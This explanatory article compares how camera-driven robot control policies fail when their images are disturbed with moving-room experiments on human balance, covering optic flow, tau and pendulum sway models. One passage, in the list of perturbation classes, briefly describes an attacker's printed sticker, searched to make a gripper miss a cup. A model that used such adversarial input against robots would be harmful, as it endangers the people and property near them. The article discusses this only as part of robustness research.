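# How trained robot controllers fail when their visual input is disturbed

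## What is a learned visuomotor controller, and what counts as a sensory perturbation?

A learned visuomotor controller is a program, nearly always a neural network, that turns camera images into robot movements. It learns from recorded or simulated robot experience instead of following hand-written rules. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until its movements accomplish the task. Roboticists call the resulting function, from sensor measurements to motor actions, a policy. Such policies now move robot arms, walking robots, drones and cars. They all depend on camera images, which can be disturbed when dirt settles on a lens, someone knocks the camera or a frame arrives late. A perturbation is a controlled change that researchers make to the policy's input to see how the robot's behaviour changes.

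An early deep-learning example is the network in *End-to-End Training of Deep Visuomotor Policies* (Levine, Finn and colleagues, 2015). It had 92,000 weights, took in a camera image and the readings of a robot's joint sensors, and output torques for the seven motors of one arm. In older "visual servoing" systems, an engineer chose which points in the image to track and wrote the feedback rule that used them to steer the arm. Many of these systems also needed calibration, a measurement of where the camera stands relative to the robot. The learned policy needs none of this, but it still depends on the camera's position, which is now encoded somewhere in the weights, where an engineer can't simply look it up and correct it.

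### From image to movement and back

A robot arm picking up a sponge repeats a cycle of sensing, computing and moving. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (Zhang, Qi and Zheng, 2025) describes a two-arm set-up in which one camera above the table and one on each wrist send 30 images a second, and each cycle has to fit into 40 milliseconds. In a large current policy, a network called a vision encoder first turns an image into a few hundred "patch tokens", lists of numbers that each stand for a small patch of the picture (*Physical AI*, 2026). A bigger network, the backbone, combines the tokens with a written instruction, and an action module turns the result into motor commands. After the arm moves, the next image shows the gripper in a new position, and the cycle starts again.

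Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, write the whole mapping as

$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t]$$

Here $I_t$ stands for the camera images at time $t$, $\ell_t$ for the instruction, and $q_t$ for proprioception, the robot's sensing of its own joints, forces and body motion. The output $A_t$ is usually a short sequence of future actions.

The true position of the sponge appears nowhere in that formula. Levine and colleagues therefore keep two things apart: the state $x_t$, meaning where everything really is, and the observation $o_t$, meaning what the sensors deliver. Writing $u_t$ for the action, the robot's behaviour in a given state is

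$$\pi(u_t \mid x_t) = \int \pi(u_t \mid o_t)\, p(o_t \mid x_t)\, do_t$$

A sensory perturbation changes only $p(o_t \mid x_t)$, the distribution of images given the state of the world. The sponge's position and the controller's weights stay the same, but the left-hand side of the equation changes, so the arm may go to the wrong place.

How long a bad image affects a robot's movement depends on how often the controller uses a new one. Closed-loop control uses fresh observations at every step to correct the movement. Open-loop control carries out a fixed plan without new observations. Most current robot policies fall in between. They compute an "action chunk", a sequence of several actions, from one observation, and the robot executes some or all of it before the policy uses a new image. Park and Levine (2026) use "open-loop" to mean this partial kind in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*. In *Measuring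 the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) compares open-loop and closed-loop control by adding a small error to one action, then either replaying the rest of the chunk (open-loop) or having the policy plan again from where the robot has ended up (closed-loop).

A controller can act for a long time without fresh input. The humanoid controller HumiAct, from *Beyond Decoupled Control* (2026), outputs 40 actions at a time in simulation, and the robot executes 30 of them at 20 per second, so one image guides a second and a half of movement. A corrupted frame spoils all of that movement if it arrives at the moment of planning, but has no effect if it arrives in between.

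Feedback only partly protects a policy from bad images. The policy can correct an error caused by one blurred frame if the next frame is clear, but when every frame has the same fault, every correction relies on faulty input. Even a brief fault can have lasting effects, because the arm has moved and the view from its new position may look like nothing in the training data.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a worst-case bound for a policy that imitates an expert. If the policy picks a wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the expert met, it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes on average over $T$ steps. This is because a mistake can happen at any of the $T$ steps and can lead to mistakes at all the remaining steps, of which there are at most $T$. A 20-second task at 25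 actions a second has 500 steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, the policy averages half a mistake per run if mistakes stay isolated, and up to 250 if each one leads to others. A policy that can recover from its mistakes does much better than this bound.

### How policies learn

In imitation learning, a person performs the task, usually by remote-controlling the robot, and the recorded images and actions become training examples. Zhang and colleagues recorded 100 such demonstrations for each of three tasks and 200 for folding a pair of shorts. The simplest version, behavioural cloning, adjusts the weights until the policy's action matches the person's action on the recorded images. The recordings mostly show successful runs, so they include few of the unusual views that the robot's own mistakes produce. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (dataset aggregation) to add these views.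 The partly trained policy controls the robot, an expert labels the situations it reaches with the correct action, and training starts again on the enlarged dataset. The enlarged dataset still includes views through a dirty lens only if the lens was dirty during data collection.

In reinforcement learning, the robot learns from scores instead of demonstrations. The robot, very often a simulated one, tries actions, a reward function scores the results, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour actions that score higher. The policy should maximise the expected sum of rewards $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$, where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. This suits walking, since a simulated robot can fall without damage. The method can also refine a policy first trained by imitation. Kadam and Parsa describe one such procedure, RECAP, which trains on demonstrations, the robot's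 own attempts and expert interventions, and takes into account how much better than expected each action turned out.

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a policy built from a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the web. Developers train this network further to output robot actions, mostly by imitation. The name dates from RT-2, a 2023 model. Most recent VLAs have three to seven billion weights, according to Kadam and Parsa, and the large ones run only a few times a second, which is one reason for action chunks. Most VLAs also take in only the current images, because processing long histories takes more computing time and a policy trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the correct action. This matters for the study of perturbations because a still image contains no motion.

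### Where the camera sits

The same fault in an image does different things to different robots. Three designs recur.

An external camera is fixed beside or above the workspace and does not move with the arm. Its image shows the hand, target and surroundings together, which makes their relative positions easy to determine. But a pixel corresponds to the same spot on the table only as long as the camera doesn't move.

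A wrist camera is mounted on the robot's hand. Hsu, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Based Manipulators Need to Also See from Their Hands*, consider raising the table, the object and the gripper by the same amount. The external camera's picture changes, but the wrist camera's view of the object stays the same. The wrist camera thus removes some kinds of variation that the policy would otherwise have to handle. However, *FoveaVLA* (2026) notes that a wrist view lacks the context of the wider scene, and *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026) notes that a grasped object can block the lens. Many robots, including the one in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory, use both kinds of camera. A fault in one view then leaves the other intact, though how well the policy uses the intact view depends on its training.

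In the walking robot, by contrast, the camera guides the route and a separate controller keeps the robot upright. On the physical HumiAct robot, a VLA takes in images from cameras on the head and outputs movement commands ten times a second. A second program, the whole-body controller, receives no images. It receives target postures 50 times a second, uses proprioception to follow them, and keeps the robot balanced. *HumanoidVLN* (2026), a simulator for humanoid navigation, has a similar split. A tracking program turns the route plan into speed and heading commands, and a walking policy trained by reinforcement learning turns those into joint torques. In such a design, a false image can send the robot off course or stop it, but it can topple the robot only indirectly, through a command that the lower controller cannot carry out safely or a route that ends in a collision. Kadam and Parsa also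 describe humanoid models that lack this protection because they output joint actions directly, with no separate balance controller.

### What can go wrong with the picture

Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, start from a base task such as "put carrot on plate" and define a perturbation as a transformation that turns it into a slightly different task. The perturbation is visual if it changes the images at the start, and behavioural if an expert would now have to act differently. Moving the carrot is both. Dimming the lamp is only visual: the right movement is the same as before, so if the robot fails, the picture is to blame and not a harder job. (The definition strains when the picture disappears altogether, since a sensible person in the dark would also slow down.)

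Another way to sort perturbations is by where they enter the control loop. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a set of robustness tests, sorts 22 perturbations this way, and ten of them act on the image. Sorting by what happens to the information in the image is more helpful for predicting failures, and it gives six classes.

The first is a change in camera pose, which is the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. For example, someone might bump a tripod so that the camera views the table from ten degrees further left. *Reflective VLA* (2026) tests much larger moves, up to 75 degrees to either side, and explains that such changes form a separate class because the image is not degraded, but the same action now changes the pixels differently.

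An appearance change alters light, texture, sharpness or noise but not geometry. For example, sunlight through a window may brighten the whole table. The number of cameras affected also matters. *Adapting Vision-Language-Action Models to Unknown Visual Disruptions During Execution* (2026) points out that a change in lighting affects every camera, whereas a cover over one lens leaves the others working.

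A covered lens is an example of missing input, where part or all of the image contains no information about the scene. *STRONG-VLA* (2026) lists everyday causes, including dirty lenses and the robot's own arm passing in front of the camera.

Late or frozen input is harder to notice because each frame looks fine by itself but shows the past. If a hand moves at 20 centimetres a second and the image is 200 milliseconds old, the hand appears four centimetres behind its real position. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) includes dropped, repeated and frozen frames, as well as sudden delays. A delay between the policy's output and the motors is a different fault, which LIBERO-MOR classifies under action.

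Another kind of perturbation is scene motion that looks like the robot's own motion. A moving camera produces optic flow, which is motion across the image, such as the outward streaming seen when the camera moves forward. Similar flow can arise while the robot stands still. If a bus filling the view of a delivery robot at a kerb pulls away, the image slides sideways much as it would if the robot were drifting. Psychologists create this mismatch between apparent and actual motion for people in a "moving room", whose walls shift around someone standing on a still floor. Robot tests seldom include this kind of mismatch. The closest of LIBERO-MOR's ten visual perturbations is camera shake, but there the camera actually moves.

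The last class is input that somebody designs to cause failure. An attacker could print a sticker with a pattern computed to make the gripper close beside the cup instead of on it. The sticker may cover very little of the picture. Unlike dirt on a lens, its pattern comes from a search through many possible patterns for a harmful one.

Tests also vary how long a perturbation lasts, which the classes don't cover. Reflective VLA keeps the camera in its new position for a whole run. The study of disruptions during execution starts the corruption between 30 and 70 per cent of the way through the task and leaves it on. LIBERO-Pro2.0 also puts an obstacle in front of the target and then removes it, which shows whether the policy can recover.

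### Failure, and what it means to predict it

A distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a policy receives in use and those it received in training. A perturbation does not always cause one. Dim light is a shift for a policy trained only in bright rooms, but not for one trained in both bright and dim rooms. The robot's own errors can also produce a shift without any outside disturbance, which is the problem Ross and colleagues describe. In real failures the two often combine, as when a perturbation pushes the robot off its usual path and the unfamiliar view from there leads to further errors.

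Researchers mostly measure failure by the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes its task. Gao and colleagues define success as a function that assigns 1 or 0 to a whole run. Researchers also need to specify which outcomes count as 0. Zhang and colleagues end a trial at success, at a time limit or at a safety stop, and count the last two as failures. They run 50 trials for each combination of task, model and test condition. That is a good number for real robots, but it still leaves wide uncertainty. If 40 of 50 trials succeed, the 95 per cent interval for the success rate, by their method, runs from about 67 to 89 per cent.

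A success rate also doesn't show how the robot failed. A gripper that closes one centimetre to the left of the cup and an arm that never moves both score 0. *Beyond Decoupled Control* therefore also records how far the walking robot strays sideways from the straight line to its goal, and how many routes it stalls on.

Calling a controller's failures "predictable" can mean three things. It can mean knowing which perturbations will cause failure, for example that an arm will cope with dim light but not with a moved camera. It can mean knowing the direction of the error, for example that if the external camera is turned so that everything appears further right in the image, the gripper will land too far right. Or it can mean knowing magnitude, such as how many degrees the camera can turn before the success rate falls below one half.

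Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. Uniform blur has no left or right, so correctly predicting that it will stop a robot doesn't help predict where the robot's hand will end up. Simple geometry may give the direction of the error after a camera turns without giving the angle the robot can tolerate, which depends on how wide the gripper opens, how varied the training views were, and whether a second camera shows the target.

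## Why do people sway or fall when the visible room moves?

People sway in a moving room because they use their eyes to sense their own movement, and they can't tell from the image alone whether their body is tipping backward or the wall is sliding away. In the classical scheme, which the physiologist Charles Sherrington set out in 1906, each sense organ had one function. The eyes sensed the outside world, while organs in the inner ear, joints and muscles sensed the body's own movement. The American psychologist James J. Gibson argued that vision does both, and he called the use of vision to sense one's own movement visual proprioception. *The role of locomotion in psychological development* gives the familiar example of a passenger on a stationary train who feels their own train move when the one on the next track does.

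Gibson built his argument on optic flow. As a person walks down a corridor, the scene streams outward from the point they are walking towards, the focus of expansion. If they step backward, the scene shrinks towards that point instead. Body sway has the same effects on a small scale. If the eye moves straight forward at speed $v$, a point at distance $r$, seen at an angle $\theta$ from the direction of movement, slides across the view at an angular speed of

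$$\omega = \frac{v}{r}\sin\theta$$

When the body sways forward, $v$ is positive and the image expands, with every point moving away from the centre of the view. When the body sways backward, $v$ is negative and the image contracts. Near walls move faster across the view than distant ones. But $v$ is only the speed of the eye relative to the wall, so a head that drifts back at one centimetre a second produces the same flow as a wall that drifts away at the same speed.

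Rogers (2021), in *Optic Flow*, stresses that all of this is geometry. It shows what information a visual system could use, but only an experiment can show whether a particular system uses it.

### Seven infants in a swinging room

People sway more when they wear a blindfold, but that could be because the blindfold makes them tense. Lee and Aronson (1974), in *Visual proprioceptive control of standing in human infants*, looked for a loss of balance whose direction depends on the direction of the visual motion, because tension can't explain such an effect. They chose infants partly because new walkers are unsteady, which should make any effect large, and partly because infants don't know what an experimenter hopes to see.

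The "room" had three walls and a ceiling of white polystyrene, with pictures on the walls. It was 3.6 metres long, 1.8 metres wide and 2 metres high. It hung on four ropes from the ceiling of a lecture theatre, with its walls about a centimetre above the floor, which stayed still. An experimenter behind the infant could swing the room silently from 47 centimetres on one side of its resting point to 47 centimetres on the other, which took about 2.5 seconds.

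The seven infants were 13 to 16 months old and had been walking for one to 22 weeks. Each infant played in the stationary room for three minutes and then had up to 20 trials. Each trial began when the infant stood still and unsupported, facing the closed end. Three observers classified the response, one from inside the room, one from outside and one from video, and the majority settled any disagreement. If the infant's posture didn't clearly change during the swing, the trial counted as no response.

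The infants moved in the same direction as the room in 75 of 92 trials (82 per cent). They swayed in 26 per cent of all trials, staggered in 23 per cent and fell in 33 per cent. In two trials an infant moved the opposite way, and in 15 there was no clear response. Between them, the seven infants had fallen once in 21 minutes of play beforehand, though they weren't on their feet the whole time, but they fell 30 times in less than four minutes of room motion. Three infants became so distressed that the experimenters stopped early, in one case after four trials.

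According to Lee and Aronson, a room swinging forward, the way the infant is facing, looks nearly the same to the infant as tipping backward. The front wall moves away, so its image shrinks, and the side walls slide forward. Only the stationary floor doesn't match a backward tip. The infant's muscles therefore push the body forward about the feet, which would correct a backward tip but makes an upright infant lean forward. Receptors in the ankles and soles register this lean, which calls for a backward push. But the image still matches a backward sway for as long as the room moves forward faster than the head. If the visual correction is stronger, the infant keeps leaning until they fall forward. When the room swings backward, all these directions reverse.

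Nothing in this loop is broken except the input. The infant corrects continually, and each correction makes things worse.

Two other explanations were possible. An infant might lean back to avoid an approaching wall, but that would explain only the backward responses. Thirteen of the 30 falls were forward, when the visible wall was moving away. The moving walls also pushed air in the same direction as the falls. Lee and Aronson judged this draught far too slight to make a child lose balance, but reported no measurement of it. The study was small, the infants contributed unequal numbers of trials, and the observers could presumably see which way the room was moving. Still, a split of 75 to two is hard to explain by chance or generous scoring.

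Lee and Aronson suggested that vision overrides an infant's mechanical senses because the limbs keep changing in length and weight, which leaves those senses poorly calibrated. The eye is already close to its final form, and the infant has had months of experience with optic flow from sitting, rocking, crawling and being carried.

### Adults sway without noticing

David Lee and Lishman tested adults in a similar room at the University of Edinburgh. The adults swayed back and forth in time with the walls, although less than the infants did. In a preview of these results, Lee and Aronson reported that adults generally swayed more in the moving room than with their eyes closed. According to Rogers, moving the room a few centimetres was enough to make them sway, and Lee described the participants as "hooked like puppets". They didn't realise they were swaying.

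A moving room also affects people who are walking or running. Lishman and Lee asked people to take a couple of steps forward while the room moved twice as far in the same direction. Although they were walking forward, the image contracted and they felt that they were going backward. The University of Edinburgh's *Perceptual Basis of Action* also describes a 1986 finding that runners tilt the same way as the room around them when it tilts.

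Rogers has two reservations about the swinging-room experiments with adults. The walls were close, with the front wall only 30 centimetres from the person's face and the side walls 80 centimetres away, and the room had no floor of its own. By the formula above, a wall at 30 centimetres produces ten times as much flow as one at three metres for the same sway. The experiments show that flow can control balance, but they may exaggerate its effect in an ordinary room, where a textured floor is also in view.

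Stoffregen (1986), in *The role of optical velocity in the control of stance*, varied the speed of the motion and the part of the view it reached. Twenty-eight adults, 14 in each of two experiments, stood inside a two-metre cube on wheels while it rolled 2.5 centimetres back and forth. In the first experiment, each movement took 12 seconds. Nobody noticed any motion, of the room or of themselves, yet their sway followed the room. In the second, each movement took three seconds. Everybody noticed the room moving, but their sway followed it less closely, so a stronger disturbance does not always cause a larger error. Stoffregen proposes that flow this fast is far outside anything natural sway produces, so the balance system has never developed a response to it.

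Sway also depended on the pattern of the flow. Near the direction of movement, flow is radial, like a starburst. Off to the sides it is lamellar, running in nearly parallel lines. Stoffregen had people look at either the front wall or a side wall, and hid parts of the room with screens. At the slow speed, lamellar flow made people sway wherever it fell on the retina, but radial flow did so only in the centre of vision.

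*Suppression of visually evoked postural responses* (Bronstein, 1986) reports a delay of about 600 milliseconds between the start of the room's movement and the shift in an adult's centre of force. The sway does not seem to depend on a feeling of movement. In *Postural sway in the moving room scenario*, Horiuchi, Imanaka and Ishihara (2021) showed 19 students a pattern of dots that slowly expanded and contracted, and had them press a button whenever they felt themselves move. Faster patterns affected both the sway and the feeling, but the researchers found no significant relationship between the two. Asking people whether they felt themselves move is therefore a poor way to find out whether an image made them sway.

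### Learning to use the flow

Adults rely less on vision for balance than infants do, partly because they can change how much weight they give each sense, which researchers call sensory reweighting. Reliance on vision decreases gradually with age. Wann, Mon-Williams and Rushton (1998), in *Postural control and co-ordination disorders*, put children and adults in a swinging room and concluded that three- and four-year-olds still depended on vision as a major source of information about posture.

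Responses to a moving room also change much earlier, at about the age when infants begin to crawl. *Do Balance Demands Induce Shifts in Visual Proprioception in Crawling Infants?* (Anderson, He and colleagues, 2019) compared 49 infants aged eight to nine months. Nineteen could not yet crawl, 15 crawled on their bellies and 15 on hands and knees. Both crawling groups had about five weeks of practice on average. Each infant sat in a bicycle seat on a plate that measured shifts in their weight, inside a small room whose side walls and ceiling could move with or without the front wall. The walls travelled 35.5 centimetres in two seconds.

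The researchers scored each response by the highest correlation between the wall's movement and the infant's during the first second and a half, where 1 would be a perfect match. These are the average scores when the walls moved towards the infant:

| Group | Infants | Side walls and ceiling only | Whole room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet crawling | 19 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Belly crawlers | 15 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
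| Hands-and-knees crawlers | 15 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

All three groups responded equally to the whole room, so even the infants who couldn't crawl were able to organise a response. The difference appeared only when the flow was confined to the sides. There the hands-and-knees crawlers responded significantly more than either of the other groups. (The zero point of this scale is uncertain. Infants scored 0.10 even when nothing moved, and the score for unrelated movements would be higher than that.)

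Anderson and colleagues suggest that balance explains the difference between infants who crawl on hands and knees and those who crawl on their bellies. An infant on hands and knees has to stay up while steering and watching the floor, and can use the flow at the edges of the view for balance and central vision for the other two tasks. A belly crawler can't fall over. But belly crawling is also hard work, so these infants may have little attention left for what they see.

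The balance explanation also fits poorly with earlier experiments, in which infants who couldn't crawl drove a small powered vehicle for 15 days. Their response to the side walls increased as well, although the vehicle supported them and they barely had to balance. This result is better evidence about causes because the researchers provided the experience of moving, instead of comparing infants who had already learned to move in different ways. Moving around under one's own control seems to be enough to increase the response. Anderson and colleagues allow for this, and propose that infants can develop the same skill in more than one way.

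Once infants depend on this flow, losing it affects them. Anderson and colleagues describe tests on a "visual cliff", a drop covered by a transparent surface. Infants who responded more strongly to moving side walls were more likely to avoid the deep side. In another experiment, experienced crawlers crossed more readily when the sides of the drop had polka dots, which provided flow, than when the sides were plain white.

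### Two ways to steer

A person walking to a doorway has to steer as well as stay upright. Gibson proposed that people steer by flow, adjusting their course until the focus of expansion lies on the doorway. This would work even for a swimmer whose body points one way while a current carries them another, because the focus shows where they are actually going. But the eyes also turn. Rushton, Harris and colleagues point out in *Guidance of locomotion on foot uses perceived target location* that an eye movement adds its own motion to the image, so the focus on the retina no longer marks the direction of travel.

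A simpler method is to keep the target straight ahead of the body and walk. This uses the target's direction relative to the walker (its egocentric direction) and needs no flow. Both methods normally produce the same path, so watching people walk can't show which one they use.

A prism in front of the eyes can help show whether people steer by a target's direction or by optic flow. It shifts the whole view sideways by a fixed angle, which makes a doorway appear in the wrong direction but leaves the relative motions within the flow unchanged. Suppose the prism shifts the view by 15 degrees and the doorway is ten metres away. Someone who steers by direction always walks 15 degrees to one side of the real doorway. Its direction changes as they approach, so they keep turning and follow a curve that bulges about a metre from the straight line. They still reach the doorway, because their distance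 from it shrinks at $v\cos 15^\circ$, where $v$ is walking speed, and the trip is only 3.5 per cent longer than the straight path. Someone who steers by flow also sets off in the wrong direction, but soon sees that the focus of expansion is not on the doorway, corrects the difference and walks nearly straight.

Rushton and colleagues ran the prism experiment in 1998, and their walkers followed the curve. Greville-Harris and Carre replicated the result in *Is optic flow used to guide walking while wearing a displacing prism?* (2001) but saw a possible flaw in the method. A prism narrows the view and hides much of the ground just in front of the walker, where the most useful flow may be. If so, people wearing prisms might steer by direction because they can't see the flow they would otherwise use.

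William Warren and colleagues at Brown University reached a different result in 2001 with a virtual reality headset, which let them add or remove optic flow while the target's direction stayed wrong. Bower, in *People on the go follow the flow*, describes the headset as a way to walk through a world with altered optics. Rogers reports that when people approached a single line in the dark, they walked almost exactly the curve expected if they were steering by the target's direction. When they could see a textured ground, their paths were much straighter. Harris and Bonas, in *Optic flow and scene structure do not always contribute to the control*, used prisms again to test the claim that people use flow in richer scenes, and concluded that neither flow nor scene structure always contributes to the control of walking.

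The results conflict less than the conclusions do. Rogers thinks that people use both sources, and that the balance depends on how visible the ground texture is and how much nearby objects shift against the background. On this view, the prism initially sends everyone off in the same direction, and the scene determines how much of the error remains. Adults also change their walking speed in response to flow (Lappe, Bremmer and van den Berg, 1999).

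Flow also helps people learn to correct for a shifted view. Brown University (2007) describes a later experiment from Warren's laboratory in which 40 people walked to a virtual doorway through a simulated prism. At first they veered about five feet (1.5 metres) off course. The half who saw flow walked straight after three tries on average, while those who saw only a target needed 20. When the experimenters removed the prism, everybody missed on the opposite side, which means they had learned a new relation between what they saw and where they walked. A turned camera on a robot's head resembles the prism, but a policy with fixed weights cannot relearn that relation from a few attempts.

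### Judging when contact will come

Flow can also indicate when something will arrive. David Lee proposed that people and animals use a quantity called tau, an object's angular size divided by the rate at which that size grows. For an object of width $S$ at distance $Z$ that approaches at constant speed $v$, the angular size is about $\theta = S/Z$ and its rate of growth is $\dot\theta = Sv/Z^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

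$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta} = \frac{Z}{v}$$

which is the time left before contact. A ball seven centimetres wide, ten metres away and approaching at 20 metres a second, has an angular size of 0.007 radians that grows by 0.014 radians a second. Tau is 0.007 divided by 0.014, or half a second. The observer needs to know neither the ball's size nor its distance nor its speed. It also makes no difference whether the ball or the observer is moving, so the ambiguity that topples an infant in a swinging room does no harm here. A lens that makes everything look twice as large does no harm either, since it doubles both numbers.

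Some of the evidence for tau comes from animals. Rogers finds the evidence convincing that gannets and hummingbirds use the growth of the image to control their movements, and cites nerve cells in pigeons that respond to it regardless of a ball's size and speed. The evidence from long jumpers is weaker. Lee and colleagues found that jumpers adjust their last few strides before the take-off board, and argued that the jumpers fit the duration of those strides to the time remaining. But the study only observed the jumpers, who could equally have been using the remaining distance.

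The main objection to tau as a general control variable is that it gives the correct time to contact only at constant speed, and people often speed up or slow down. A driver 20 metres from a wall at ten metres a second has a tau of two seconds. If the driver is already braking at three metres per second squared, the car will stop after about 17 metres, short of the wall, but tau is still two seconds. To decide whether to brake harder, the driver needs more than the current value of tau, such as its change over time or an estimate of distance. Rogers also warns that experimental results can be consistent with tau without ruling out the other information people have, and doubts that any single source guides an action in all circumstances.

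## How much sway does a false visual motion cause, and when is vision discounted?

How much people sway in a moving room depends on how much weight their balance system gives to vision and how firmly their muscles resist a lean. Researchers measure this sway as visual gain, which is the size of the body's sway divided by the size of the scene motion that caused it. If the walls tilt by two degrees and the body follows by one, the gain is 0.5. The simple mechanics of balance can also make the gain exceed one, so that a person leans further than the room does.

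### A pendulum held up by late corrections

The body can be modelled as a rigid pole of mass $m$, hinged at the ankles, with its centre of mass at height $h$. When the pole leans by a small angle $\theta$, gravity pulls it further over with a torque of about $mgh\,\theta$. The toppling stiffness, $mgh$, is the torque that gravity adds for each unit of lean. To oppose this torque, the nervous system has to estimate the lean, using the eyes, the vestibular organs (motion and gravity sensors in the inner ear), and proprioception from the ankles and feet. In the independent channel model, which *Slow dynamics of human balance control* describes as widely used, each sense has a weight and the weights sum to one.

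Now tilt the visible scene by $\theta_s$ while the floor stays still. Vision measures the lean relative to the scene, $\theta-\theta_s$, and the other senses measure the true lean. If vision has weight $w$, the estimated lean is

$$\hat\theta = w(\theta-\theta_s)+(1-w)\theta = \theta - w\theta_s$$

The muscles respond with a torque of $K$ per unit of estimated lean, plus a damping torque of $B$ per unit of its speed, both after a delay $T$. With $J$ for the body's moment of inertia, the motion is

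$$J\ddot\theta(t) = mgh\,\theta(t) - K\hat\theta(t-T) - B\dot{\hat\theta}(t-T)$$

If the scene moves slowly, the acceleration, the damping and the change during the delay are all negligible. What remains is $mgh\,\theta = K(\theta-w\theta_s)$, which gives the visual gain

$$G=\frac{\theta}{\theta_s}=\frac{wK}{K-mgh}$$

The corrective stiffness $K$ has to exceed $mgh$, or the body falls. The gain depends on how far $K$ exceeds $mgh$, and that difference is small. If, for example, $K = 1.3\,mgh$, a visual weight of 0.2 gives a gain of $0.2\times1.3/0.3$, or about 0.9. A weight of 0.7 gives a gain of about 3, so a scene that tilts by two degrees makes the body lean by about six.

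A tilting floor has the same effect through the ankles, with the weight of proprioception in place of $w$. In *Implementation of a Central Sensorimotor Integration Test for Characterization of Human Balance*, Peterka, Murchison and colleagues (2018) compared two people on a floor that tilted by two degrees. Both gave proprioception a weight of 0.42. The healthy person had a stiffness of 1.36 $mgh$, while the other, who had lasting balance problems after a mild brain injury, had a stiffness of 1.18 $mgh$. This 13 per cent reduction raised the predicted gain from 1.6 to 2.8. Both predictions were close to the measured gains, and the injured person later fell during the test.

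A larger stiffness $K$ would reduce the gain, but corrections arrive after a delay $T$, which weakens the damping $B$. For slow sway, the delayed torque is roughly $K\theta - KT\dot\theta$, so the delay reduces the damping by $KT$. In 40 healthy adults who watched a scene tilt by two degrees, Peterka and colleagues estimated $K$ at 1.24 $mgh$, $B$ at 0.50 $mgh$ seconds and $T$ at 0.21 seconds. The delay thus cancels about half the damping ($1.24\times0.21=0.26$). Doubling the stiffness without shortening the delay would cancel all of it, and the body would swing back and forth. The delay therefore keeps $K$ only slightly above $mgh$, which leaves the gain high.

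The full model of Peterka and colleagues includes a slow feedback from muscle torque that the simple formula leaves out. This feedback brings the body back towards upright when the motion is slower than about 0.1 cycles a second. The formula therefore overestimates the gain for very slow motion and fits best at moderate frequencies, where the gain peaks. Above about one cycle a second, the legs and trunk stop moving together, so a single pole no longer describes the body.

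It also leaves out the passive stiffness of muscles and tendons, which resists a lean without delay or sensing. If passive stiffness is a tenth of active stiffness, the gain falls by almost 30 per cent. Researchers disagree about how large passive stiffness is. *A Cortico-Basal Ganglia-Thalamic Network Model Linking Intermittent Postural Control to Sway-Related Beta-Band Oscillations* sets it at 80 per cent of $mgh$, so the muscles only need to act now and then. Assländer and Peterka (2014), in *Sensory reweighting dynamics in human postural control*, give a good argument against large values. Passive tissue pulls the body along with a tilting floor regardless of sensory input. If it were half as stiff as the active system, the gain for floor tilts could never fall below about 0.66, but they measured gains of 0.25 and 0.28.

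### When the ankles stop helping

Because the weights sum to one, vision can gain weight only if another sense loses some. Peterka and Benolken tested this in 1995 by having people stand on a platform that tilted with their body, so that their ankle angle barely changed however far they leaned. When the visible scene tilted by small amounts, people on this platform swayed up to almost three times as far as the scene. On a fixed floor, where the ankles gave accurate information, the sway was about a quarter as large.

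The illustrative weights of 0.7 and 0.2 produce nearly the same contrast, but this isn't strong evidence, since the weights can take any value that fits. A better reason to believe that the weights change is that people on such a platform stay up at all. If the ankles kept a weight of 0.5 while indicating no lean, only half of the corrective torque would remain. In the example, that is 0.65 $mgh$, less than the $mgh$ needed to counter gravity. To stay upright, a person would need a stiffness above 2 $mgh$, which the delay makes impractical, or would have to shift sensory weight to the eyes and inner ear. People without working vestibular organs have no accurate sense to shift it to when they close their eyes, and *Visual Modulation of Human Responses to Support Surface Translation* (Akçay, Lippi and Mergner, 2021) notes that they tend to fall on this kind of platform.

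### Sway stops growing

With a fixed gain of 0.9, a scene that tilted by 20 degrees would make people lean by 18. Healthy adults don't respond this way, because their gain falls as the scene motion grows. The 40 adults in the 2018 study gave vision an average weight of 0.117 when the scene tilted over a range of two degrees and 0.055 when it tilted over four. With their measured stiffness, the formula gives gains of about 0.60 and 0.28. Multiplied by the scene motion, that is about 1.2 degrees of sway in one case and 1.1 in the other. The scene moved twice as far and the predicted sway hardly changed, an effect known as saturation. (These estimates are rough: the model accounted for about three quarters of the average sway that scene motion caused, against some 95 per cent for floor tilts.)

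Peterka (2002), in *Sensorimotor integration in human postural control*, measured this over a wider range. He tilted the scene, the floor or both by between half a degree and eight degrees, in six conditions that gave people different combinations of accurate, inaccurate and missing sensory information. The response was close to linear at any one size of motion, but the gain fell as the motion grew. When he fitted the pendulum model to the data, stiffness, damping and delay changed little as the visual motion grew, so the fall in gain had to come from the weights given to each sense. Healthy people relied more on the inner ear as the motion grew. People with severe vestibular loss couldn't do this, and their gain stayed nearly constant.

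Sway grows more slowly as the visual motion gets larger, but it does not always stop growing. In *Self versus Environment Motion in Postural Control*, Dokka, Kenyon and colleagues (2010) showed ten adults a virtual room that moved back and forth by between 1 and 150 centimetres, with peak speeds from 1.2 to 188 centimetres a second. The gain was close to one at the lowest speeds. Across their data and two earlier data sets, it fell roughly as the scene's speed to the power −0.78. Sway therefore grew as speed to the power 0.22, so doubling the scene's speed increased sway by only about 16 per cent. For patients with vestibular loss, the gain's exponent was −0.22, so doubling the speed increased sway by about 72 per cent.

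The body can still respond to a moving scene when the gain is close to zero. *Visually induced postural reactivity is velocity-dependent at low temporal frequencies* reports gains near zero once the scene moves faster than four degrees a second, but the body kept swaying, at a speed that levelled off at around 0.13 degrees a second forwards and backwards and 0.21 from side to side. This limit on sway speed would explain another result from 1995, that sway saturated at a smaller size when the scene oscillated faster, since the body would have less time to move before the motion reversed.

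### How fast the weights change

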